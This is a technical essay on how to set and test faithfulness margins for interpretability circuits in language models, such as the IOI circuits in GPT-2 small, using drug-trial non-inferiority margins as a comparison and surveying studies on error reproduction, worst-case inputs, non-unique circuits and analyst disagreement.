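This doesn't make an autoencoder worse than noise, because a random error in a space with hundreds of dimensions falls mostly on directions that the model may hardly use, whereas an autoencoder's errors may fall on directions that carry information. The control does show that distance is a poor basis for a margin, since two replacements can be equally close to the original activation and differ fourfold in the harm they do. Loss recovered avoids this problem because it measures the harm, but it depends only on the probability given to the correct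 token, so a replacement can score perfectly while changing the probabilities of all the other tokens.

The errors also follow a pattern, so a researcher can't treat them as random noise that will average out. According to *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, a linear formula can predict about half of the error vector from the original activation, and the passages that larger autoencoders reconstruct poorly are mostly the same ones that smaller autoencoders do.

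*Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* trained autoencoders from different random starting points and tested whether they learned the same directions, using random directions as a control. On a small transformer trained to do arithmetic, the reconstruction error stopped improving by the 20th pass through the data, when the directions from different runs matched no better than random ones. The directions kept converging for more than 1,000 further passes and ended up matching about 2.4 times as well as random directions. A margin on reconstruction error would have accepted the autoencoder at the 20th pass, when its directions still depended almost entirely on the starting point.

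### What the controls imply for the margin

The value of passing a test depends on how often bad explanations pass it. Suppose 90% of good circuits fall within the margin. If 80% of random circuits do too, a pass multiplies the odds that a circuit is good by about 1.1 (0.9 / 0.8). If only 5% of random circuits do, a pass multiplies those odds by 18. The margin could be 10% in both cases, so its size alone doesn't determine how strong the evidence is.

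Random circuits therefore set an upper limit on the margin. In Gao and Gao's test with symbols, the random set fell short of the model by 0.65 nats, so it would have passed with a margin of 0.70. This limit resembles M1 in a drug trial, but researchers can measure it directly, using the same prompts and ablation as for the circuit. If the random circuits do better than the empty one, their loss sets a stricter limit than the ablated baseline does.

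A random circuit is still easy to outperform. Researchers make subtler mistakes, such as leaving out one group of heads, so a better control is a circuit with a known part missing. Drug trials can include a low dose of the established treatment for the same purpose. The naïve circuit in the IOI experiment was accidentally such a control, because it lacked the backup and negative name movers. Its average logit difference was closer to the full model's than the fuller circuit's was, so that measure failed to detect the missing heads.

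## Whether an average score can hide wrong answers on particular inputs

A circuit can match the full model's average and still differ from the model on particular prompts, because a shortfall on one prompt can cancel a surplus on another. In the invented example below, two circuits have the same average logit difference, so both score 90% (with a baseline of zero).

| Prompt | Full model | Circuit A | Circuit B |
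|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | −2.0 | −1.8 | 1.0 |
| Average | 2.5 | 2.25 | 2.25 |

Circuit A stays within 0.5 of the model on every prompt, while circuit B differs from the model by at least 1.5 on every prompt. On the fourth prompt, the model scores the wrong name higher than the right one. Circuit A does too, but circuit B scores the right name higher.

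Averaging the absolute differences would reveal circuit B's larger errors (2.5 on average, against 0.35 for circuit A). But this average can still hide a rare large error. A circuit that is off by 0.1 on 99 prompts and by 10 on the hundredth has an average absolute difference of about 0.2.

### Whether circuits reproduce the model's mistakes

*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether circuits make the same mistakes as the models they are meant to explain. A circuit that answers correctly where the model fails can't explain why the model failed.

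GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 IOI prompts. The researchers measured how often each circuit chose the same name as the model, separately for the prompts the model got right and the ones it got wrong. They tested Wang and colleagues' manual circuit and circuits from three automatic methods. ACDC removes edges one at a time as long as the output hardly changes, EAP-IG estimates each edge's importance from gradients, and Edge Pruning learns which edges to keep. All three try to match the model's output probabilities, even where the model is wrong. With mean ablation, the results were:

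| Circuit | Size | Faithfulness score | Same answer when the model is right | Same answer when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 26 heads | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | about 260 edges | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

Flipping a coin between the two names would reproduce half of the model's errors. The circuits reproduce fewer because they usually pick the right name on the prompts where the model picks the wrong one. A rule that always picks the right name would agree with the model on 99.1% of all prompts, slightly more than the manual circuit's 98.8%. Readers can't tell from either overall figure that the rule would reproduce none of the model's errors and that the circuit reproduces few of them.

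The results depend on the type of ablation. With resample ablation, the manual circuit reproduced 40.6% of the errors, but its agreement on the other prompts fell to about 91% and its faithfulness score fell to 0.644. With optimal ablation, it reproduced only 10% of the errors.

Some circuits did reproduce errors well. On the docstring task, where the model chooses among 14 variable names and is wrong about 35% of the time, an EAP-IG circuit of 500 edges reproduced 69.4% of the errors and 65.6% of the right answers under mean ablation. Its faithfulness score was 0.651, so it would fail an 80% pass mark. The manual docstring circuit scored 1.017 and would pass, but it reproduced only 35.8% of the errors. It reproduced more of the right answers (77.1%), but agreed with the model on 62% of all prompts, compared with 67% for the EAP-IG circuit. Among the four docstring circuits tested this way,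 those with higher faithfulness scores reproduced fewer errors.

A small difference between the two kinds of agreement isn't always a good sign. Switching the manual docstring circuit to resample ablation narrowed the difference from 41 points to 8, mainly because the circuit's agreement on right answers fell to 47.2%.

### Rare errors and close calls

The rarity of errors on IOI can't fully explain why circuits reproduce wrong answers less often than right ones, although errors make up less than 1% of IOI prompts and so give circuit-finding methods few examples. Zhang and colleagues also used multiple-choice science questions from MIB, and on the harder set the language model Gemma-2 2B was wrong on 38.4% of the questions used to find the circuit. A circuit with 1% of the model's edges still reproduced 80.3% of the model's right answers but only 54.4% of its wrong ones.

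When the search gave errors half of the total weight, ACDC's circuits for IOI reproduced 37.0% of the model's errors instead of 9.3%, but agreement on its right answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. Because right answers are much more common, these circuits agreed with the model less often overall.

Another possibility is that when the model makes an error, its top choice has only a narrow lead over its second, so a small disturbance can change its answer. To test this, the researchers paired each error with a right answer on which the top choice had a similar lead. For Llama-3.1 8B on the harder science questions, this pairing removed the gap between right answers and errors. A circuit with 2% of the edges reproduced 54.9% of the errors, compared with 80.0% of all right answers but only 46.7% of the paired ones.

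On IOI, most of the difference remained. The manual circuit reproduced 94.9% of the close right answers but only 14.8% of the comparable errors. So closeness alone doesn't explain why the circuit misses most of the errors. It seems to lack whatever pushes the model towards the wrong name.

### Restoring the missing heads

Zhang and colleagues searched 3,574 possible additions to the manual circuit to find what it was missing. Each addition was one attention head's output at one kind of position in the sentence. The search rewarded additions that reproduced the model's errors, penalised any that reduced agreement on right answers too much, and selected 63.

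On 26,000 new prompts, which included 225 errors, the extended circuit reproduced 75.1% of the errors, up from 14.2%. Agreement on right answers fell from 99.34% to 98.93%. Random extensions with a similar structure reproduced between 17% and 41% of the errors. Raising the score of the repeated name until agreement on right answers fell by the same amount reproduced 20%. The extension therefore did more than make the circuit wrong more often. In a further check on 5,200 prompts, agreement on right answers fell by 0.85 points, more than the half-point the researchers had been willing to accept.

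This repair would barely change an overall agreement score. The extended circuit matched the model on 137 more errors but 106 fewer right answers, a net gain of 31 prompts in 26,000, or about 0.1 percentage points.

The researchers then traced how the restored heads produce the wrong name. Some carry information about the object being given, which changes the signal the S-inhibition heads send to the name movers. Copying only this changed signal into the original circuit produced the model's wrong answer on 120 of the 137 newly recovered errors. When the researchers replaced the information the restored heads get from the object with information from the word "snack", the circuit gave the right name on 107 of the 137. The usual account of the IOI circuit doesn't include the object.

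### Worst-case inputs

Two years earlier, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, had already found signs that the object matters. They looked for the prompts on which published circuits differ most from the model. For each task they ran a million pairs of a prompt and a second sentence that supplied the replacement values, and measured the KL divergence between the circuit's and the model's predictions. These are the results when the second sentence closely resembled the prompt, as in the original studies:

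| Circuit | Average | 99th percentile | Worst found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| IOI | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |

The worst IOI prompts look ordinary. In one, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house, and then Jacob gives a necklace. The model predicts "Stephen" as the recipient, but the circuit confidently predicts "Jacob". Many of the worst prompts involved a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspected that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. But a basketball also appeared often, and they described other failures as "random and inscrutable".

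The greater-than circuit performs best here, although it did worse than the IOI circuit in Shi and colleagues' equivalence test, which did not account for the size of each difference.

A limit on the worst case would depend heavily on the replacement values. When the second sentence could be any other sentence for the same task, the worst result for the greater-than circuit rose from 0.60 to 5.31. Even then, the circuit's most likely answer matched the model's in all ten worst cases.

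Random sampling can't establish the worst case, because an untested prompt may produce a larger failure. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculated that 1,049 independent prompts are enough to use the sample's 99.5th percentile as an upper limit on the true 99th percentile with 95% confidence. A similar calculation gives about 31,000 prompts for the 99.9th percentile with 99.9% confidence.

### Variants of the same task

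Failures can also cluster in one kind of prompt. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the grammar, complexity or subject matter but not the task. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the others. In 43 of the 136 pairs of variants, both circuits worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs only one did, and in 7 neither did.

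In one task, the prompt lists which object is in which box and asks about one box. In the model Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. An average over all positions would have hidden this difference.

The counts are less informative about how serious the failures are. Rai and colleagues counted a failure whenever a circuit fell short of the variant's own circuit by more than random variation in the test prompts would explain. Like an ordinary significance test, this criterion shows that a difference exists, but some of the 86 one-way failures could be too small to matter.

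A high score on a mixed set of prompts doesn't imply a single mechanism. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit for addition scored −0.17 on the box task, and a circuit for the box task scored 0.12 on addition. A circuit found on an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. Most of its edges belonged to only one of the two original circuits, so it was largely the two circuits combined.

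Another response is to keep only the components that don't depend on the exact choice of prompts. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) run a circuit-finding method on many random subsets of the data and keep the components it selects nearly every time. They can then guarantee, with a stated confidence, that adding, removing or replacing a few examples would not change the decisions about those components. On language tasks, the resulting circuits had up to 80% fewer edges and were at least as accurate. The guarantee covers only which components belong to the circuit, so a stable circuit can still give different answers from the model.

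### One margin, several margins or a limit on every input

Researchers therefore have to choose what the margin applies to. A single margin on the average is the easiest to test. It suits someone who wants a general account of how a model does a task and can accept being wrong about some prompts. It doesn't ensure that the explanation is right about the model's errors on IOI, because those errors are too rare to affect the average much.

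Setting separate margins for subgroups can keep an average score from hiding wrong answers on particular kinds of input. A researcher could require one level of agreement on prompts the model gets right and another on prompts it gets wrong, or set a margin for each template or object. Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting agreement separately for right and wrong answers, at several circuit sizes. They consider reproducing the model's errors necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation, because a crude adjustment to the output can reproduce some errors without explaining them. On the science questions, adding a fixed amount to each answer letter's score raised one circuit's agreement on errors from 38.5% to 62.8%.

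Testing subgroups separately takes more data. Zhang and colleagues had to run 26,000 prompts to get 225 errors, and with 225 errors the 95% interval around 75.1% extends about 6 points on each side. Requiring every subgroup to pass also makes a good circuit more likely to fail by chance. If it has a 90% chance of passing in each of ten independent subgroups, it has only a 35% chance of passing in all ten.

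The researcher also has to know which subgroups matter. Rai and colleagues tried to find them automatically by grouping prompts on which the same edges seemed important. The grouping separated the two variants in all seven pairs where neither variant's circuit worked on the other. On the remaining pairs, the groups were not consistently more informative than random ones. Automatic grouping may therefore miss the subtler differences that an average is most likely to hide.

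The strictest choice is to limit the performance gap on every input, which requires a mathematical proof because sampling can't establish such a limit. This suits uses where a single failure is serious, such as ruling out deception.

### What a proof costs

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) prove limits on how far a circuit's outputs can differ from the full model's for small image classifiers. They join the circuit and the full model into one network that gives both the same image. A program then checks whether any slightly altered version of that image can make their outputs differ by more than a chosen tolerance. If none can, the limit holds for all of the infinitely many alterations in the permitted range.

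Circuits chosen by testing sample images stayed within the tolerance throughout the range in only 9.5–46.5% of cases, depending on the dataset. Circuits proven to stay within it were only slightly larger. On one standard set of photographs, they had about 19 components instead of 16, but finding one took about 50 minutes instead of a quarter of a second. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current checking programs can't handle the largest models. Their guarantee also covers only images close to the ones tested, and someone still has to choose the tolerance.

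Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, use an explanation of a model to prove a minimum for its average accuracy over all possible inputs. They trained tiny transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The explanation is that the model's one attention head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it. Their proofs use this explanation to avoid checking every input, and assume that whatever it leaves out lowers accuracy as much as possible.

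| Proof | Calculations needed | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Use a small part of the explanation | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% |

Better explanations allow shorter proofs or higher guarantees, so the proofs can also measure faithfulness. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) uses them to compare rival explanations of another small network. But the guarantee is about average accuracy, so it doesn't identify the inputs on which the model fails or show that the explanation predicts those failures.

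The shortest proofs guarantee much less accuracy than the models achieve because small unexplained effects add up. An ablation can show that one such effect is harmless. For example, when the researchers removed the influence of the numbers' order on attention, accuracy stayed at 99.9%. But a proof that doesn't account for how the remaining effects combine must assume they all push towards the wrong answer. Some of the short proofs guaranteed almost zero accuracy for models that are almost always right. Gross and colleagues expect this problem to persist in larger networks.

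### Whether the remaining differences are noise

Some differences between a circuit and a model may have no explanation worth finding. Vaintrob's argument about levels of precision implies that a circuit matching the model on every input would have to include accidents of training, and it could become too large to understand. Complete explanations are hard to find even for very small networks. In *AlgZoo* (2026), the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded the work on compact proofs, published networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters as challenges for researchers who want to understand a model fully.

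In *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024), ARC argues that proof is too strict a standard for large networks, because a proof has to rule out every way unrelated parts could interact. ARC would instead assume that the parts don't interact unless someone points out a pattern. People reason this way when they expect a tenth of the digits of π to be zeros, which nobody has proved.

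ARC also proposes a way to decide whether a pattern is worth including in an explanation. It adds the bits needed to state the explanation to the bits still needed to describe the behaviour given that explanation, and prefers the smallest total. For example, a network of logic gates has eight inputs and always outputs "true". Listing its output for all 256 possible inputs takes 256 bits. Describing the pattern that makes one half of the network the exact opposite of the other takes only 23 bits and leaves nothing else to explain. If no pattern gives a smaller total than the list, ARC accepts the list as the explanation.

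A rough calculation of this kind suggests that many of the IOI errors are more than noise. Specifying which 63 of the 3,574 possible additions to include takes about 450 bits. Describing the model's choices on the 26,000 test prompts takes about 1,770 bits given the original circuit's choices, and about 1,000 bits given the extended circuit's. The additions therefore save about 770 bits, which is more than the 450 needed to specify them. With fewer than about 15,000 prompts, the saving would have been less than 450 bits.

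The tracing experiments support the same conclusion, since one changed signal accounted for 120 of the 137 recovered errors. Unrelated accidents would be unlikely to share a route through the model. The extended circuit still misses 56 of the 225 errors, and those 56 could be noise or have a cause the search didn't find.

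## Whether different explanations pass the same margin

Two new drugs can both pass a non-inferiority comparison with the same established treatment and still act on the body in different ways. Regulators can accept this because they approve drugs for their effects. Researchers propose a circuit to explain how a model works, so it matters more if two very different circuits pass the same margin. A score within the margin shows that a circuit performs well enough, but another circuit might perform just as well.

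### Different circuits with the same score

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* calls the circuits for a task non-unique if two different ones are both ε-faithful, meaning that each one's accuracy is at most ε below the full model's. That alone is a weak finding, because adding one harmless edge to a faithful circuit produces another faithful circuit. The paper therefore also measures overlap, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either.

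The researchers searched for an IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, then searched again with a penalty for reusing edges from the first circuit. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges. With all other edges set to zero, each circuit picked the right name on every prompt. They shared 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. Two random sets of those sizes would share about 46. On eight other datasets, the overlap between paired circuits was 5–11%.

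Searches can find different circuits even without the penalty. In 20 searches that differed only in their random starting points, the circuits averaged 987 edges and almost perfect accuracy, but only 20 edges appeared in all of them, compared with 11 when the penalty was used.

Those 11 edges alone reach over 90% accuracy. The researchers then found a circuit of three edges that reaches 86.7%. It runs from the input to the first MLP, then to one late attention head, then to the output.

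This circuit would pass a margin of 15 percentage points, but it probably doesn't work the way the model does. The three edges give the head no information about which words to attend to, so it must attend to all of them about equally. Wang and colleagues had classed this head as a negative name mover, which lowers the scores of names it attends to. It then lowers the repeated name's score more than the other name's, so the circuit picks the other name. If this reading is right, the circuit gets its answers from a crude count of the names, without finding the repeated name or copying the other one.

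The paper argues that no single edge is necessary, because the full model stays at least 99.8% accurate without any one of the three. But removing any two of them drops its accuracy to about 31%, which is worse than guessing. When the researchers banned all three edges, they found good circuits only by searching separately on each order of the names. The many circuits may therefore be less independent than their 4.1% overlap suggests.

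### Explanations with no gap at all

Many different explanations can pass even a margin of zero. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks so small that every possible circuit could be checked. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's answers perfectly.

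They then counted every interpretation of each circuit, meaning every assignment of logic gates, such as AND and OR, that fitted its neurons' activations. The average circuit had 536 interpretations, for a total of about 45,500. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps. Both algorithms fitted the network perfectly, in 159 ways altogether.

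When a network's hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Choosing the smallest circuit didn't single out one explanation, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a circuit.

Results from toy networks may not carry over to language models. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of selected groups of neurons in pretrained language models. Alternative explanations were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

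Méloux and colleagues also consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different basic quantities but make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network could use any explanation that works, but someone who wants to know which algorithm it runs can't find out by requiring a smaller gap, because the competing explanations already have no gap.

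### How often analysts would disagree

Researchers usually run one search and report one circuit. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) repeated the search on 100 resamples of the prompts. Across three models and three tasks, the average overlap between circuits was 56%. They tentatively suggest requiring 80% overlap before calling a circuit stable.

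Méloux and colleagues also varied the search settings. On the greater-than task in a small Llama model, six of the seven settings produced circuits whose outputs differed from the model's on about 20% of inputs. The circuits from two of those six settings shared less than a tenth of their edges with the most typical circuit. They caution that this instability doesn't prove that several good explanations exist, because small samples and approximate search methods can also cause it.

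In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked what this instability would mean for regulation. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation that covers "the general logic of the AI system". A circuit could supply part of that documentation, but only if a second competent analyst with the same model and software would find a compatible circuit.

Mahale preregistered the study, fixing the analysis plan before the main run. It covers seven choices that an analyst makes when looking for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small:

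- what the search tries to preserve
- how to ablate components
- which sentences supply the replacement values
- which metric scores the circuit
- how strict the rule for choosing the circuit's size is
- how to word the prompts
- which prompts to sample.

Every option came from published work. One search objective crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations. In 8,279 of them (52.3%), no circuit met the rule for choosing a size. The other 7,561 each yielded a circuit, which a fixed program turned into a statement about which layers mainly produce the behaviour and how many components take part.

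Mahale measures disagreement by the chance that two circuits picked at random produce statements that differ:

$$1 - \sum_c \frac{n_c}{N} \cdot \frac{n_c - 1}{N - 1}$$

Here $N$ is 7,561 and $n_c$ is the number of circuits that produced statement $c$. The rate was 73.2% (95% interval 72.5% to 73.8%), and its maximum with nine possible statements is 88.9%. The most common statement, produced by 41.1% of circuits, was that the behaviour comes from many components, mainly in the early layers. The next, produced by 28.5%, was that it comes from a few components, mainly in the late layers.

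| What Mahale controlled | Pairs that disagree |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| Same sample of prompts | 73.1% |
| Same kind of ablation | 70.1% |
| Same metric | 59.4% |
| Size left out of the statement | 57.3% |
| Same circuit size | 27.5% |
| Same circuit size, and size left out of the statement | 27.1% |
| Random circuits of the same size | 42.3% |

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. All 2,692 circuits with 5,000 edges or more produced the same statement. Judging from the counts, it was the one about early layers, so these circuits account for most of the 3,107 behind that statement. The statement about late layers comes from smaller circuits. Even among circuits of equal size, analysts would disagree about the location more than a quarter of the time. Random circuits of equal size lead to disagreement more often, so the circuits do contain some information.

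Discarding the combinations that yielded no circuit also affects the result. It removed 77.9% of the combinations that used sufficiency, which tests the circuit alone, but only 0.3% of those that used comprehensiveness, which tests the model without the circuit. As a result, 52% of the remaining statements rest on comprehensiveness, instead of the planned 25%. Removing a circuit can badly damage the model's performance even if the circuit can't do the task alone. A third of the circuits had only ten edges, and the smallest ones were right on about 51% of prompts, which is close to chance. Many of the circuits would therefore fail any reasonable performance margin, so 73.2% isn't the rate of disagreement among good circuits.

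The study covers one model and one task. Mahale has preregistered a repeat on Pythia-160M but had not run it when the paper appeared.

### A tolerance on agreement

Mahale proposes that a company may file a statement if

$$\pi^* \ge 1 - \alpha$$

where $\pi^*$ is the share of defensible analyses that lead to the most common statement and $\alpha$ is the tolerance. The margins discussed so far limit the loss of performance, while this one limits disagreement between analysts. With a tolerance of 20%, the loosest that Mahale considered, 80% of analyses would have to agree, and only 41.1% did. The company would list the analytic choices that a competent analyst could defend, cite a source for each, publish the program that turns circuits into statements, and report $\pi^*$. The regulator wouldn't have to decide which choices are correct.

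Analysts can agree on a statement that is wrong or empty. In Mahale's control, random circuits with 1,000 edges or more always led to the same statement because they touched every attention head and MLP, so they would pass the rule with a $\pi^*$ of 100%. Vaguer descriptions also make agreement easier. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of whole components are consistent across examples but similar for unrelated tasks, while circuits made of single neurons are specific to a task but vary between examples. The rule would therefore need to be combined with a performance margin and a comparison with random circuits.

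Even if 80% of analysts reach the same statement, two analysts picked at random will disagree about a third of the time.

### Whether different circuits carry out one computation

The strongest reply to these findings is that circuits with different edges may do the same thing. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this on a copying task, in which the model reads a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" and should continue with "D". They used five samples of words, four from frequency bands ranging from rare to common and one mixed, and ran three searches per sample in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

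In the largest model, circuits from the same band overlapped by only 38%, and circuits from different bands by 37%, so the low overlap between bands doesn't show that the model copies rare and common words differently. Edges that appeared for at least three of the five samples recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. When Makou and colleagues added edges found for only one band to the edges common to all five samples, the other bands benefited 81–97% as much as that band did.

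They also checked that their method could detect different mechanisms. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on the first token, copying from the prompt or answering from a memorised table. In six models, separate ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components, and edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. This control gives the copying result assay sensitivity, meaning evidence that the method can detect a difference when there is one. A finding of "no difference" alone would not provide that evidence. However, nobody has shown that the method detects competing mechanisms in ordinary pretrained models.

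Mahale disputes this reading for IOI, using a measure from Makou and colleagues. Pairs of Mahale's circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of prompts, but their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015. Mahale concludes that the circuits aren't interchangeable.

Neither side's agreement figures show whether the circuits share a mechanism. In the models above 70 million parameters, pairs of the copying circuits agreed on 78–93% of examples. But each circuit was right on roughly 88–96% of examples, so pairs would agree on about 79–92% even if their mistakes were unrelated. The evidence for one mechanism therefore has to come from the experiments with shared and added edges. Mahale's kappa is hard to interpret because circuits that perform at chance will show no agreement beyond chance, whatever they have in common. Kappa also stayed below 0.05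 among the larger circuits, which were right up to 95% of the time. Those circuits make different mistakes, but they could still reach their right answers in the same way.

The two studies also varied different things. Makou and colleagues used the same search method and task throughout and changed only how common the words were, while Mahale changed the search method. One method may keep finding variants of a single computation, while other methods find other parts of the model. Even if all of Mahale's circuits belonged to one computation, a regulator would still receive contradictory statements about where in the model that computation happens.

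Settling such disputes requires a test of whether two mechanisms are the same. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes one for comparing two models. Researchers alter the parts of each model outside its circuit, which shouldn't change its algorithm. They then check whether the two models' activations are as similar to each other as each model's are to those of its own altered versions. On a task with six known solutions, four based on sorting and two on counting, the similarity score averaged 0.43 between different sorting solutions and 0.01 between sorting and counting solutions. Whether two mechanisms are the same may therefore be a matter of degree. The method can't easily decide between rival circuits in one model, though, because researchers must know beforehand which parts lie outside the circuit.

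### Whether a tighter margin leaves fewer explanations

Tightening a margin can only remove explanations, because any circuit that passes at 5% also passes at 10%. It may still leave many, as with the 85 circuits for XOR, which all had a gap of zero and so pass at any margin.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* gives a mathematical reason to expect the same of language models. If a model scores the right answer far above the others, small changes to its logits don't change its answer, so different circuits can match its accuracy exactly. The paper proves that such circuits exist by counting. If there are more possible circuits than distinguishable patterns of scores, two circuits must produce nearly the same pattern.

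This counting argument guarantees that two circuits resemble each other only when the test has few prompts. The proof treats GPT-2 small as having 156 removable parts, which allows about $2^{156}$ circuits. If each prompt's score can take 100 distinguishable values, a test with 24 prompts has more possible score patterns than there are circuits, so every circuit could have a different pattern. Even on a smaller test, the argument doesn't show that the two matching circuits resemble the full model, which is a separate assumption.

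None of these studies varied only the margin and counted how many circuits passed. The nearest evidence suggests that what a test measures matters more than how strict it is. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* compares two versions of Edge Pruning on IOI. The least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6% when the search rewarded only the right answer, and by 34% when it rewarded matching all of the model's output probabilities. The second version's circuits were somewhat larger, but random circuits of that size would overlap by less than 1%. The second version's circuits were also slightly less accurate (97.0% against 98.7%), so a strict margin on accuracy could favour the less reproducible circuits.

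Requiring an explanation to cover more behaviour may also reduce the number of explanations that pass. When Méloux and colleagues trained one small network on several logic gates at once, each gate had fewer valid explanations, at least up to four gates.

There is only weak evidence that better-performing circuits agree more. In Mahale's study, accuracy rose with circuit size, but disagreement between circuits of equal size did not fall steadily. It was 45% at 10 edges, 34% at 20 and 57% at 2,000, then zero from 5,000 edges up, where only one statement remained. Larger circuits also overlap more by chance. Elimadi's standard copy of GPT-2 small needed 16,000 edges for 95% faithfulness, and two random sets of that size would overlap by about a third.

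Researchers who can't narrow the candidates to one circuit can restrict their claims to what the passing circuits share. Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three searches and keeping the edges that most of them find. For models with a billion parameters or more, they recommend at least five searches.

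## Who chooses the margin, and when

A drug company planning a non-inferiority trial usually proposes the margin itself, and a wider margin makes its drug more likely to pass. Doctors and statisticians have long criticised how companies and investigators use this freedom. Interpretability researchers have more of it, because the same person usually finds the circuit, picks the score and decides what score is high enough.

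### Margins that fit the budget

The number of patients a trial needs depends heavily on the margin. *Through the looking glass* (Schumi and Wittes, 2011) gives the example of an established treatment that works in 50% of patients. If the new treatment is equally good, a trial needs about 2,100 patients in each group for a 90% chance of ruling out a loss of 5 percentage points. With a margin of 10 points, it needs about 525 in each group, because doubling the margin divides the number by four.

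Some investigators therefore first work out the largest trial they can afford and justify the margin afterwards, which Schumi and Wittes call "not exactly a secret". A small budget makes success less likely in a trial meant to show that one drug is better than another, but in a non-inferiority trial investigators can make up for it by widening the margin.

EMA rejects margins chosen for feasibility, though FDA makes some allowance for it by letting new heart drugs preserve only half of the comparison drug's effect.

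Some of the widest margins come from trials of medical devices. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of cardiology trials, found comparisons of coronary stents and heart valves with relative margins above 1.5, which allow the new device more than 1.5 times the older one's risk of bad outcomes. In many of these trials, the new device offered patients no clear benefit in exchange, or only a theoretical one. For example, the designers of a dissolving scaffold for arteries expected it to cause fewer late blood clots than ordinary stents and to require a shorter course of anti-clotting drugs. The review uses this scaffold to illustrate that expected benefits may not appear, or may turn out to be harms.

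### Margins that follow the results

Suppose a company runs a trial to show that its drug is better than the established one. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 7 points worse to 3 points better, so the trial fails. If the company then picks a margin of 8 points, it can announce that the drug is non-inferior. If the interval had reached 9 points worse, the company could have picked a margin of 10.

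EMA strongly discourages setting or changing a margin after the trial, because a company would struggle to prove that the data did not influence the choice. It also warns that a trial designed to show superiority may have the wrong comparator for a non-inferiority claim. Schumi and Wittes accept switching from a superiority claim to a non-inferiority claim only if the investigators had fixed a margin beforehand.

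Other researchers claim non-inferiority without testing for it. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* reviewed 16 studies. Four set no specific margin, and seven ran an ordinary test for a difference and treated a non-significant result as proof of non-inferiority.

Regulators also have to make judgements after the results are in. In *New Drug Approval* (2010), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal agencies for Congress, examined 18 drugs that FDA had approved based on non-inferiority trials. GAO reports that FDA disputed a margin for three of them. One was Exjade, which treats iron buildup from repeated blood transfusions. FDA rejected the company's margin but found in the same trial that patients' iron levels fell even though their transfusions continued. FDA could therefore conclude that Exjade was better than a placebo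 without relying on the margin.

Another was Noxafil, which prevents fungal infections. The FDA said the company had not adequately explained its margin of 15%. But Noxafil did better than its comparator in one trial and was at most 3% less effective in the other, so a much stricter margin would have led to the same decision.

Companies have complained that FDA doesn't tell them what it wants. They objected mainly that M2, the largest clinically acceptable loss, was "vaguely" and "subjectively" defined in the 2010 draft guidance. According to Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes*, FDA gave no new definition in the final version. A formula would make FDA's decisions easier to predict, but it couldn't determine how much illness is worth accepting for a more convenient drug.

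### How many trials give a reason

Many published trials state a margin without explaining it. *Methods of defining the non-inferiority margin in randomized, double-blind controlled trials* reviewed 273 trials published between 2000 and 2015. Only 115 (42%) gave any information about how the investigators had defined the main margin, and only 47 based it on evidence of the established treatment's effect.

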